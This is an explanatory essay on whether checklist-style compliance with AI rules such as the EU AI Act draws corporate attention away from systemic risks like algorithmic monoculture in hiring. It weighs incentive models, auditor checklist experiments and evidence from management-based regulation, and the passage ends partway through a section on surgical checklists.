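# Does checklist compliance in corporate AI governance crowd out attention to systemic risk?

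## What checklist compliance and systemic risk mean inside a company

Corporate AI governance is the set of policies, roles and checks through which a company decides which AI systems to build, buy and use, and on what terms. Until recently companies did much of this voluntarily. Now they have duties under privacy, employment and product safety law and, in the European Union, under a dedicated statute, the AI Act. Most of these duties require a document, such as an assessment, a log, a notice to staff or an audit report. Some critics worry that producing these documents takes up the time of the few people who might otherwise ask about harms that no company causes alone.

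Checklist compliance means meeting a rule by completing a set list of documents, checks or sign-offs, whether or not anyone has examined the risk behind the rule. Systemic risk, in the broad sense relevant here, is the risk of harm that arises from many organisations' systems together or falls on society at large, and that no single company's records would show. Organisational attention is the staff hours, budget, board time and management concern a company gives to an issue. Crowding out happens when compliance work causes systemic risk to get less attention than it otherwise would.

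It is hard to tell whether checklist compliance crowds out attention to systemic risk. An auditor can count the assessments a company filed and check who signed them, but if a risk team never discussed whether its main AI supplier also serves every competitor, there will be no record of the omission. There is also no identical, unregulated company to compare it with. Researchers therefore have to work indirectly, either by comparing companies before and after a law, or inside and outside its scope, or by asking staff what they stopped doing.

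### Who does the work, and what is on the list

In a small firm, one lawyer or founder may do all the AI governance. Large companies usually split it. Lawyers decide which rules apply to a system and how to classify it. A privacy team writes the data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that EU privacy law (the GDPR) requires before risky processing of personal data. Risk and compliance staff keep the register of AI systems, collect paperwork from suppliers and prepare for audits. Product and engineering teams run the tests and supply the facts that the other teams document. The board, or one of its committees, approves the policy and typically reads a summary a few times a year.

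The AI Act treats a tool that screens job applicants as a high-risk system, meaning an AI system in a use that the Act regulates closely, such as hiring, credit or medical devices. An employer that buys the tool is a "deployer", a company that uses the system, and the vendor is the "provider", which develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the employer must follow the vendor's instructions, give competent and trained people the authority to oversee the tool, ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative, monitor the tool in operation, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants, affected workers and workers' representatives that it is using the tool.

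The vendor has a longer list, which includes a quality management system, technical documentation, logs and a conformity assessment, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 16* page. A conformity assessment is how a provider demonstrates that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.

A company can also move from the deployer's short list of duties to the provider's long one without noticing. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), a law-firm guide that Microsoft promotes, gives an example from recruiting. A company whose recruiters use an AI assistant to translate or summarise CVs remains a deployer. If they use the same vendor's toolkit to build an agent that scores, ranks and shortlists candidates, the company may become the provider of a high-risk system.

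These requirements are sensible. Logs let an investigator reconstruct a decision, and a person with real authority can overrule a bad one. But nearly every item concerns one system at one company. The provider's risk management duty covers the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that its system can pose to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider comes closest to a wider view because it must collect experience from its customers after the sale, but the purpose is to find faults in its own product that need correcting. An employer could complete every item on its list without learning that nine of its competitors use the same tool.

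### The AI Act's tiers and dates

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes four tiers: prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many tasks and which developers can build into many products.

| Tier | Examples | Main duties | Rules apply from |
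|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; generators of non-consensual intimate images | Do not sell or use | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| High-risk, stand-alone (Annex III) | Recruitment, credit scoring, education | Risk management, data governance, documentation, logs, human oversight, conformity assessment | 2 December 2027 |
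| High-risk, inside regulated products (Annex I) | Safety components of medical devices | The same, alongside existing product law | 2 August 2028 |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes, synthetic text | Tell people that they are dealing with AI; mark generated content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by generators already on the market |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | None specific to the tier | n/a |
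| General-purpose models | Large language models | Technical documentation, copyright policy; for the most capable models, assessment of systemic risk | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |

The two high-risk dates replace the original ones, which were 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2027 for those inside regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved both, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates. According to the recitals, late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities had together made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". Lawmakers also softened a duty that applies across the tiers. Companies now have to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, rather than ensure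 a sufficient level of it, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains.

As of December 2026, no company has to meet the high-risk duties yet, so anything it does about them is preparation. A high-risk system already on the market when its date arrives comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. CMS reads this to mean that a vendor that lawfully places even one unit on the market before the deadline can keep distributing the same design under the old rules. A popular hiring tool could therefore remain in wide use for years without any of the documentation required for high-risk systems.

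### Four meanings of systemic risk

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) quotes a standard definition by Kaufman and Scott, who describe it as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to breakdowns in its parts, with correlation among most or all of the parts as the evidence. For example, one bank's failure can bring down others that lent to it or held the same assets. EU financial law defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption of the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy.

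The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks each year. Carey notes that the law never defines the term. Instead, it lists categories: the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to civic discourse and elections, and harm to minors and to people's well-being. In this sense, a platform can create systemic risk on its own if it is large enough.

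Article 3(65) of the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines systemic risk narrowly as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. Carey argues that the drafters used the term as a stand-in for their uncertainty about these models and left developers to settle much of its meaning. He adds that the Act recognises systemic risk in the model, but a product that puts the risk into effect may escape real oversight unless it falls into one of the high-risk categories.

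Researchers often use "systemic risk" more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classifies effects on the labour market and on human autonomy as systemic risks. This is close to the wide sense used here, since such effects are felt across society and build up from thousands of separate decisions to adopt AI.

The difference matters for any company that searches its obligations for the word "systemic". Suppose many employers screen applicants with the same narrow tool, trained only to predict job performance. Any resulting harm would be a very clear case of systemic risk in the wide sense, but it would fall outside all three legal meanings because it involves no bank, very large online platform or general-purpose model.

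### Ten employers, one screening tool

Ten employers each use an automated screening tool that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants, and a qualified person applies to all ten. If the tools err independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 6 in a million. If all ten employers use the same tool and it gives her the same result each time, the chance is 30%. Among 100,000 qualified people who apply to all ten, the shared tool would shut out about 30,000, compared with fewer than one on average for the independent tools.

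In both cases, each employer's tool wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants, and even a careful audit of a single employer would find nothing else. The average qualified applicant also receives the same number of wrongful rejections, three from ten applications (10 × 0.3). But independent errors spread those rejections across all the applicants, while a shared tool wrongly rejects three of every ten applicants at all ten employers and the other seven at none.

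Partial overlap between the tools' decisions is enough to do damage. Suppose that all the tools reach the same verdict for one applicant in ten and err independently for the other nine. Each employer's rejection rate is still 30%, but the chance that all ten employers reject an applicant is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰, or about 3%. That is roughly 5,000 times the chance if the tools always erred independently. Detecting this requires following the same applicants from one employer to the next.

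To the applicant, the pattern looks like bad luck. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for job after job and was rejected each time. He eventually learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm, which had seemingly detected his mental health condition and marked him down for it.

### What researchers have measured

Real employers share tools, partly because few organisations can afford to build their own, as *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out. In spring 2023, the vendor HireVue supplied screening algorithms to more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten biggest US federal agencies. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) hypothesises that outcomes converge whenever systems share components,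 such as training data or an underlying general-purpose model, even if the systems come from different vendors.

The largest body of evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play short online games, and pymetrics trains a model for each client on the game results of at least 50 of that client's current employees. The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The models did not recommend 42% of applications, and the researchers count these as rejections because a recruiter facing thousands of applications is unlikely to look at them.

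Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation from any of them. Ten independent decisions at the average rejection rate would shut out only about 1 person in 6,000. That figure is rough because rates differ between positions, but the researchers' own baseline uses each position's actual rate, and the observed share of people shut out clearly exceeds it at every number of applications. The result fell between the two extremes of the ten-employer example, as one would expect from a vendor that reuses the same game results for 330 days but usually trains separate models, with only 42 models serving more than one employer.

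It is harder to say how much of that 4% the vendor caused. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicant quality, so they cannot tell wrongful rejections from correct ones. If some applicants are weaker, competent employers will tend to agree about them even without a shared tool. The researchers compare their result with an earlier experiment, in which economists sent some 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms and rejections across firms matched the independent baseline almost exactly. But the economists had made the résumés equally appealing, which removes most of the differences in quality that could make employers agree. The comparison therefore cannot fully separate the effect of a shared vendor from the effect of real differences between applicants.

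A simulation in the same paper is more informative. Pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models and got results for 939 people. Each was recommended by at least 52 models, so nobody was unsuitable for every job. Even so, when the simulated applicants applied only to a plausible range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the outcomes had been independent.

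Harm to one person does not show that monoculture is worse for job seekers overall. If firms fill the same number of posts either way, another applicant gets the job when one is excluded. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* therefore looks beyond the screening stage and examines who ultimately gets jobs, which Bommasani and colleagues had no data on.

The researchers found a second effect that bears directly on checklists. US regulators look for discrimination with an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group. A ratio below 0.8 invites scrutiny if it is also statistically significant. Across all of the vendor's data, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, and the vendor's own earlier analysis had found no cause for concern. When the researchers calculated the ratio for each position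 separately, about 11% of positions failed this test for Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants had applied to at least one of those positions. Official guidance for New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools appears to let auditors pool data from several employers. An employer could then file a clean audit even if its own model failed the test.

The vendor's records complicate the definition of systemic risk a little, because one company did hold the evidence that people were being rejected everywhere, at least within its own part of the market. But no employer held that evidence, and it came to light because outside researchers asked for the data and linked the applications.

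### Crowding out, symbolic compliance and neglect

If one of the ten employers passes every audit but nobody there has ever asked who else uses the tool, an outsider cannot tell from the file why nobody asked.

When a company completes its compliance checklists but gives little attention to systemic risk, one possible explanation is crowding out. For example, a risk analyst may have planned to map the suppliers the company shares with its competitors before her manager moved her to AI Act documentation for a year. Another is symbolic compliance, in which policies, trainings and audits signal obedience to a law while practice stays much the same, as when a company commissions and publishes a bias audit but doesn't change the tool. A third is neglect, in which nobody planned to look at shared suppliers and nobody would have, even if the AI Act had never passed.

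Crowding out and symbolic compliance are different problems, though people often confuse them. Symbolic compliance is a failure to deal with the risk a rule addresses. Crowding out concerns risks the rule doesn't mention, so it can happen even in a company that complies perfectly. A company with less of one problem can have more of the other. If it complies only for show, it can adopt a template policy in an afternoon and may have plenty of time for other questions, though it may not use that time. A company that takes its duties seriously, tests its tools and trains its overseers may have no time left.

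The three companies also need different remedies. Lighter paperwork frees the analyst in the first company. In the second it removes a formality and changes little else, and in the third it saves money that nobody will spend on systemic risk. If a company gave systemic risk ten hours a year before the law took effect, compliance can have taken away at most ten, so any estimate of crowding out has to start from how much attention the company gave the subject beforehand.

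## The view that compliance takes attention away from systemic risk

The strongest form of the argument that compliance crowds out attention to systemic risk concerns a company that already gave systemic risk some real time, then tried in good faith to obey a new law. Four mechanisms could still reduce that company's attention to systemic risk. Managers can think about only a few issues at once, and some of those will now be compliance issues. Staff put more effort into work that somebody checks. People who see a completed form tend to assume that someone has dealt with the risk. People who work from a list tend to overlook whatever the list leaves out.

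Staff spend less time on systemic risk when their attention is limited and rewards favor other work. Completed forms and checklists that omit risks can do damage even when staff have time to spare, because staff see no reason to spend it on systemic risk.

### Managers can think about only a few issues at once

Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, argued that what a company does depends on what its decision-makers pay attention to. He drew on the idea from psychology that focusing on one thing makes people more likely to notice and act on it, and less likely to notice or act on anything else. He also drew on the organisation theorist Herbert Simon's idea that companies steer this focus. Their rules determine which issues reach which meeting, who attends, how long it lasts and which papers are available. Joseph and colleagues (2024), in *Research frontiers on the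 attention-based view of the firm*, describe the theory as influential in research on strategy.

Suppose a board committee meets four times a year and allows twenty minutes for AI. After a new law, the compliance team brings it a policy to approve, a register of AI systems to note and an audit finding to close, each with a deadline. These items use up the twenty minutes. One director has been wondering whether the company's competitors all buy the same model from the same supplier, but she has no paper to present and no deadline to point to. She leaves the question for the next meeting, which has the same kind of agenda, so the committee can keep putting it off without anyone deciding that it is unimportant.

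Ocasio's account also gives a reason to expect the effect to shrink over time, because practice reduces the attention that a task needs. An experienced driver, unlike a learner, changes gear without thinking. A compliance team may likewise need less attention for its hundredth assessment than for its first. If compliance does crowd out attention to systemic risk, it should do so most in the first years of a law, and companies preparing for the AI Act's high-risk duties are now at that stage.

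Prompts also affect what people pay attention to. Ocasio cites field experiments in which people littered less where they could see a single piece of litter than where the ground was clean, apparently because the lone piece reminded them of the norm. If one cue can redirect attention like that, a question about shared suppliers on a compliance form might draw attention to systemic risk. The problem with existing forms would then be their questions more than the time they take.

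### Staff work hardest on what somebody measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer wants several things from an employee but can measure only some of them. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of the basic skills on the test.

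The simplest version of their model has two tasks. The employee puts effort t₁ into one and t₂ into the other. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus on each task's measured results, at rates α₁ and α₂. If f₁ and f₂ stand for the results that effort produces, the employee chooses the efforts that maximise

α₁f₁(t₁) + α₂f₂(t₂) − C(t₁ + t₂)

where C is the personal cost of the effort. The cost depends only on the total, so an hour on either task is equally tiring, and each extra hour costs more than the one before. The employee adds hours to each task until one more would bring in only as much as it costs.

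If the employer then raises the bonus on the first task, the employee spends longer on it. Total effort rises, which makes each additional hour on either task more burdensome. The second task still pays its old rate, so the employee spends less time on it. If nobody can measure the second task at all, α₂ is zero and the employee does it only out of interest or conscience. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the employer may then do best to pay a flat wage with no bonus for either task.

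A regulator is in a similar position to the employer. It can check whether a vendor has a conformity assessment and penalise the vendor for lacking one, but it has no comparable measure of how well a risk team has thought about ten employers rejecting the same applicants. Penalties therefore act like a bonus for producing documents. The company may pass this incentive on to its staff, for example by judging a compliance officer on how many assessments she completes. If the same staff are also responsible for thinking about systemic risk, they will think about it less.

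Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest grouping the easily measured tasks into one job and the others into another. In a company with a separate systemic risk analyst on a flat salary, compliance incentives would draw much less attention away from systemic risk. The result also depends on how work on one task affects the effort the other requires. If writing an assessment made it easier to spot systemic risks, a stronger incentive to write assessments could increase attention to both.

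### An illustration with 100 hours

A small model with invented numbers shows how large the shift could be. A team has 100 hours a month and spends c of them on compliance and s on systemic risk. It values the result at

a√c + b√s

where a and b are the weights that it gives to the two kinds of work. The square roots stand for diminishing returns: the first hour on a subject achieves more than the fiftieth. The team does best when the last hour on each side adds the same value, which means a/(2√c) = b/(2√s), or c/s = (a/b)².

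Before the law, the team gives both kinds of work equal weight (a = b = 1) and splits its time evenly. The law then penalizes missing documents, which raises a to 3, and the ratio of compliance hours to systemic risk hours becomes 9 to 1.

| Situation | Weight on compliance (a) | Total hours | Compliance hours | Systemic risk hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| After the law, same team | 3 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
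| After the law, double the hours | 3 | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| After the law, five times the hours | 3 | 500 | 450 | 50 |

Systemic risk loses 80% of its hours even though the team cares about it as much as before (b has not changed). Adding staff helps slowly because nine of every ten new hours go to compliance, so the team needs 500 hours in total to get systemic risk back to 50.

Nearly all of this argument depends on the total number of hours being fixed. Suppose instead that the company can buy as many qualified hours as it likes at a constant price, and that 100 hours was the right amount to buy before the law. The law changes neither the value nor the cost of an hour spent on systemic risk, so the company would expand the team to 500 hours and keep 50 of them on systemic risk. The argument therefore works only if attention is hard to expand, because qualified people are scarce, the budget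 has a ceiling or the work needs a senior manager whose day is already full. Board time is harder to expand than document-writing time, because a company can hire more writers fairly easily but can't do much to lengthen a board meeting.

### A completed form reassures people

Someone in a company worries about an AI system and writes up the concern. The write-up gets a status, such as "assessment complete". Senior managers see the status on a dashboard but never read the assessment. They reasonably conclude that a colleague has dealt with the concern, and they point to the status when someone raises the concern again.

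Protection of any kind can create a false sense of security. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the example of dams and levees, which make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain. When a flood does come, it destroys more, and the average yearly loss can be higher than before the dams were built.

The best-known industrial case is BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion in March 2005 killed 15 workers and injured more than 170. BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, whose January 2007 report distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers falls, vehicle accidents and other injuries to individual workers, which happen often enough to count. Process safety covers leaks, fires and explosions, which are rare and can kill many people at once. BP had judged process safety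 at its US refineries mainly by injury rates, and the panel found that it had mistaken improvements in those rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. BP's process safety audits had a similar weakness, because auditors concentrated on whether legally required management systems were in place and much less on whether those systems worked.

Texas City involved a real company with a real budget, but it fits the crowding-out argument only in part. US law already had rules on process safety, so the risk that BP misjudged was on a list, and the failure of the audits is closer to symbolic compliance than to crowding out. The danger also lay inside one plant, where BP's own records could have shown it. And the panel investigated because a refinery had exploded. Refineries with low injury rates and sound processes don't get such panels, so the case can't show how often a low injury rate hides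 poor process safety.

Experiments on auditors allow a fairer comparison, because researchers can give a checklist to only some participants. Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* summarises an early one that Pincus published in 1989. Pincus asked auditors to judge the risk of fraud in a company's accounts and gave some of them a questionnaire listing possible warning signs. The questionnaire made no significant difference when the case contained no fraud, but when there was fraud, auditors with the questionnaire rated the risk lower than auditors without it. Pincus suspected that auditors with the questionnaire considered fewer relevant signs, or that it gave them a balanced mix of good and bad signs while unaided auditors focused on the bad ones.

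Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a real fraud case from the files of the US securities regulator. Some received a standard risk checklist and some did not. Separately, some received a standard audit programme, a ready-made set of procedures, while others designed their own. The auditors with the checklist rated the risk lower than those without it. Those with the standard programme planned less effective procedures, judged against a benchmark validated by a panel of experts, and were no more willing to call in fraud specialists. Auditors who rated the risk higher were more likely to want a specialist, so a checklist that lowers the rating probably also makes auditors less likely to call one in.

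Wood's explanation for the false comfort is that a list of warning signs gives auditors a picture of the typical fraudulent company, and they compare the client with it. Any detail that doesn't match makes the client look a little safer, even if it has nothing to do with fraud, such as which paid holidays the client gives. She tested this by having 140 senior auditors from the Big Four accounting firms, with just over three years' experience on average, rate the risk of a fictional publisher of college textbooks. Irrelevant details lowered the ratings more among auditors who had the checklist than among those who didn't, even when the case pointed strongly to fraud.

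These results are more worrying than a finding that checklists waste time, because the auditors with a checklist were looking for the risk it covered and were still not concerned enough about it.

### People overlook what a list leaves out

Systemic risks are usually missing from the checklist. Slovic and colleagues studied this kind of omission in 1978 using a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes, for a car that won't start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

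Two other groups of students saw trees with three of the six branches missing. If they had noticed the gap, they would have added the missing causes' share to "all other problems". The instructions had warned them that the main categories probably did not cover every possibility. The researchers later repeated the test with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | Share in "all other problems" with the full tree | Share it should have had with the shortened tree | Share people gave it |
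|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students assigned most of the missing share to the causes still listed. In a second study with the same result, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. This lower estimate may matter more for a company, because a shorter list of risks can leave people believing that the total risk is smaller. An "other risks" box is unlikely to solve the problem, since the students had a similar option.

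Slovic and colleagues say the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, which seems a little harsh. Given the same shortened tree, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", while the students moved only about 16%. The study had only sixteen mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject showed less bias, though they still adjusted too little. An experienced risk officer would probably notice more of what a checklist lacks than a new recruit would.

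Psychologists disagree about the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations and put most weight on availability, meaning that causes on the page come to mind more easily than causes that are not. Another possibility is that people start by dividing the total evenly among the headings and then adjust too little. In that case, the students hadn't forgotten about ignition faults, but the number of headings had set their starting point. Better reminders would help if the cause is availability, but might not help if people are adjusting too little from an even split. Either way, whoever designs the form unintentionally influences the estimate.

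Risk analyses can omit common-mode failures, which closely resemble systemic risk. In a common-mode failure, a single cause disables several systems that were supposed to be independent. Slovic and colleagues cite the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. An inspector who checked each cooling system separately could have passed all five. Similarly, ten employers could each audit the same hiring tool without considering that a single flaw in it would affect all ten.

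### The same arguments about AI rules

Leong and Kumarasamy, lawyers who advise companies on AI, report in *Responsible AI governance shouldn't start — much less end — at legal compliance* that some clients treat the legal categories as covering all the risk. These clients have begun to ask why they need to do anything about a system that is not "high risk" under the EU's AI Act or Colorado's AI law. This suggests that a legal category can lead people to stop looking for risks. But the clients may just as well be neglecting risk for other reasons, and an anecdote from two advisers can't show which explanation is right.

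In *AI governance beyond compliance*, Ravindra argues that governance drifts towards documenting controls, setting up review committees and keeping audit trails. These are much easier to measure than whether workers can still meaningfully challenge an automated recommendation when their institution discourages disagreement. The argument is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's. Loss of human autonomy is a systemic risk in the wide sense, so this would be a case of measurable work displacing attention to systemic risk. Ravindra proposes making human agency a measurable objective, which follows the logic of the incentive model, though a poor measure could become another form to complete. His article is an opinion piece and offers no data on where governance teams spend their time.

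Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that companies respond to rules based on risk categories by reorganising. They may split a system into parts, rebrand it or shift functions to another firm, which moves risk from regulated uses to unregulated ones and from visible companies to obscure ones. For example, a vendor facing the high-risk rules for a tool that ranks job applicants might instead sell a CV summariser and a separate sorting template, and argue that neither is high-risk. Applicants could end up with much the same ranking and fewer safeguards. Meanwhile, companies still covered by the rules produce more documents and certifications. Paz grants that these can improve transparency and accountability, but says their growth creates a "false sense of control".

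This kind of displacement differs from crowding out because the vendor in the example has plenty of attention and uses it to avoid a category. A larger compliance budget would not stop the avoidance. Paz's account supports the idea that paperwork falsely reassures people, because an observer who counted only completed assessments would see compliance rise and miss the harm that had moved elsewhere. He relies on the general theory of complex systems and presents no data showing that AI rules have had this effect.

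In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that a long run of international declarations on AI, from Bletchley in 2023 to New Delhi in 2026, has created an appearance of protection without any means of enforcement. People who believe that someone is governing AI, he argues, put less pressure on politicians to do it. He makes an exception for non-binding texts that lead towards binding law, such as the early European principles behind the AI Act. Companies under the AI Act face enforceable duties, so his criticism applies to them only by analogy, and he would probably prefer their checklists to another non-binding declaration.

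### From one person's task to a whole company

Most of the factual support for this view comes from the experiments, which tested individuals on single tasks. Slovic and colleagues had students fill in one page about cars, and Asare and Wright had auditors judge one case. The results show that people can feel too safe after using a list and that they underestimate what it omits. They can't show that compliance takes time from work on systemic risk, because participants didn't have to choose between the two.

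Real audits also involve several people, as *How do audit seniors respond to fraud risk* (Emory Business, 2012) points out in discussing an experiment. Auditors who were told of a material weakness, a serious flaw in the client's financial controls, rated the risk of fraud higher and changed their plans more. But mostly they increased sample sizes across the board, which took more effort and was no better at uncovering fraud, and few aimed their checks at the specific danger. A manager or partner reviewing such a plan might have caught the mistake. Wood reports earlier research in which irrelevant details swayed senior auditors but not partners or experienced managers. The US auditing standard on fraud also includes a brainstorming session (Alon and Dwyer, 2010, *The impact of groups and decision aid reliance on fraud risk assessment*), so the checklist is not the audit team's only way of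 thinking about fraud.

Companies can also divide their attention in ways that one person can't. In Ocasio's theory, a firm's attention is spread across its many meetings, procedures and teams, each with its own focus. A compliance team can work on its register while a strategy team studies dependence on suppliers, and neither has to slow the other down. Crowding out would then occur mainly where both kinds of work need the same person, such as the only lawyer handling AI governance at a small firm, or someone at the top of a large one. Involving several people could also make things worse, because each person who forwards a completed form gives the next another reason not to open it.

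None of these experiments recorded how many hours company staff spent on systemic risk before and after a law. The closest evidence from inside companies comes from neighbouring fields, such as Ari Waldman's interviews about privacy work and surveys of the staff who compile sustainability reports. Until someone records staff hours in AI governance, the 40-hour drop in time spent on systemic risk in the allocation model is an illustration. The actual drop at a given company could be anywhere from zero to all the time it used to spend on systemic risk.

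## The view that compliance builds the capacity to see systemic risk

In the allocation model, systemic risk loses 40 hours because the team's total stays at 100. Defenders of compliance dispute that the total is fixed, arguing that a new legal duty brings in additional staff and money. They also argue that the duty produces information that makes each hour spent on systemic risk more productive.

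Suppose an employer's departments have bought AI tools separately for years, and nobody has a list of them. A law then requires the company to appoint someone to oversee each hiring tool, keep its logs and tell applicants about it. The company hires a governance lead, who spends her first two months compiling a register because she can't do any of this without one. She also gets a slot at the board's risk committee. While filling in the register, she notices that three departments depend on the same vendor, and she wonders how many other employers do. A year earlier, the company had no governance lead to notice this, no register to show it and no meeting at which to raise it. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan's interviews with corporate privacy officers are the usual evidence that regulation can create influential posts.

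Defenders also say that checklists settle routine matters quickly, which leaves people free to think about unusual ones. They add that when many companies report in the same format, an outsider can combine the reports and see risks that no single company could see alone.

### Laws that require companies to plan

A regulator can tell a company which equipment to install or what result to reach. It can also require the company to identify its own hazards and plan for them, which Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call management-based regulation. The law specifies what the plan must contain, such as a list of hazards, steps to reduce them and a way to monitor the results, and leaves the rest to the company. Some versions also require the company to carry out the plan and open its records to inspectors.

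Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach makes most sense when regulators can't easily measure the harm and companies differ too much for one technical fix. Meat processing meets both conditions. Inspectors could not see or smell the bacteria that make people ill, and laboratory results could arrive after perishable meat had to ship. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore required each plant to chart its process, list the hazards at each stage and identify the "critical control points", the steps where it could remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. The plant sets a limit for each point, checks it on a schedule, and records and corrects any breach. The AI Act places a similar risk management duty on providers of high-risk systems.

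On this view, a company won't study a hazard if it expects the search to cost more than it will gain, so some hazards go unexamined even when fixing them would have been profitable. A legal duty to look removes that choice. In a footnote, Coglianese and Lazer add that regulation may work because it focuses managers' attention on new concerns and counters their habit of settling for what is good enough, though they leave this for future research. Ocasio's theory also allows for this effect, since a new procedure can bring a new issue to managers' attention.

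Early results looked good, but the comparisons were weak. After the meat rules took effect, the share of samples with Salmonella fell by 10% to 60%, depending on the product, but there were no unregulated plants for comparison. Coglianese and Lazer also cite a 40% fall in damage claims in the chemical industry between 1987 and 1997 as a sign that similar planning rules for chemical accidents worked. Those rules date from 1992 and 1996, so about half the period had passed before either existed.

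Bennear (2007) made a better comparison in *Are management-based regulations effective*. Fourteen US states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, and she used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare plants that were subject to these laws with plants that were not. Plants under the laws made larger cuts in the total pounds of toxic chemicals they released and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also found effects on toxic releases, using differences in when states adopted pollution prevention programmes and how they designed them.

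Bennear's result is evidence against the view that planning duties produce only paperwork. Massachusetts, for example, required companies to write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to follow the plans. Her study leaves open whether the plants became more alert to anything else, since the laws were about their own releases.

### Adding up what many companies report

Bennear could compare so many plants because they all reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal register. According to *Can adoption of pollution prevention techniques reduce pollution substitution* (2019), 21,550 facilities reported 370,000 pollution prevention steps to it between 1991 and 2012. Each factory's file shows only its own emissions, so anyone who wants to know what people in a town downwind are breathing also needs the neighbouring factories' files, in the same units.

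Sabel, Fung and Karkkainen proposed regulation based on this kind of pooling in *Beyond Backyard Environmentalism*. Local units would set their own environmental targets within broad limits and report in detail on what they tried and what happened. Regulators would combine the reports and use them to revise the minimum standards and targets for all units, and each unit would learn from the others' results.

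If the ten employers with the same screening tool each kept a register that named the vendor, product and version in a standard way, an official with all ten registers could sort them by product and see the overlap. She still wouldn't know how many applicants all ten had rejected, but she would know which vendor to ask.

This works only if outsiders can read the reports and the entries identify systems consistently. Massachusetts treated its companies' plans as proprietary and kept them from the public, so a company might learn from its own plan, but outsiders could not combine the plans. If one employer's register lists the reseller and another's lists the underlying model, sorting the entries won't reveal the overlap. Most research on how mandatory reporting changes companies concerns sustainability reports.

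### What surgical checklists show

The best-known evidence for routine checks comes from operating theatres. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Most items are simple facts, such as the patient's identity or whether the sponge count is complete. But the check before the first cut also gives the team time to discuss problems that a list can't anticipate. The surgeon describes any critical or unexpected steps, and the anaesthetists and nurses raise their own concerns.

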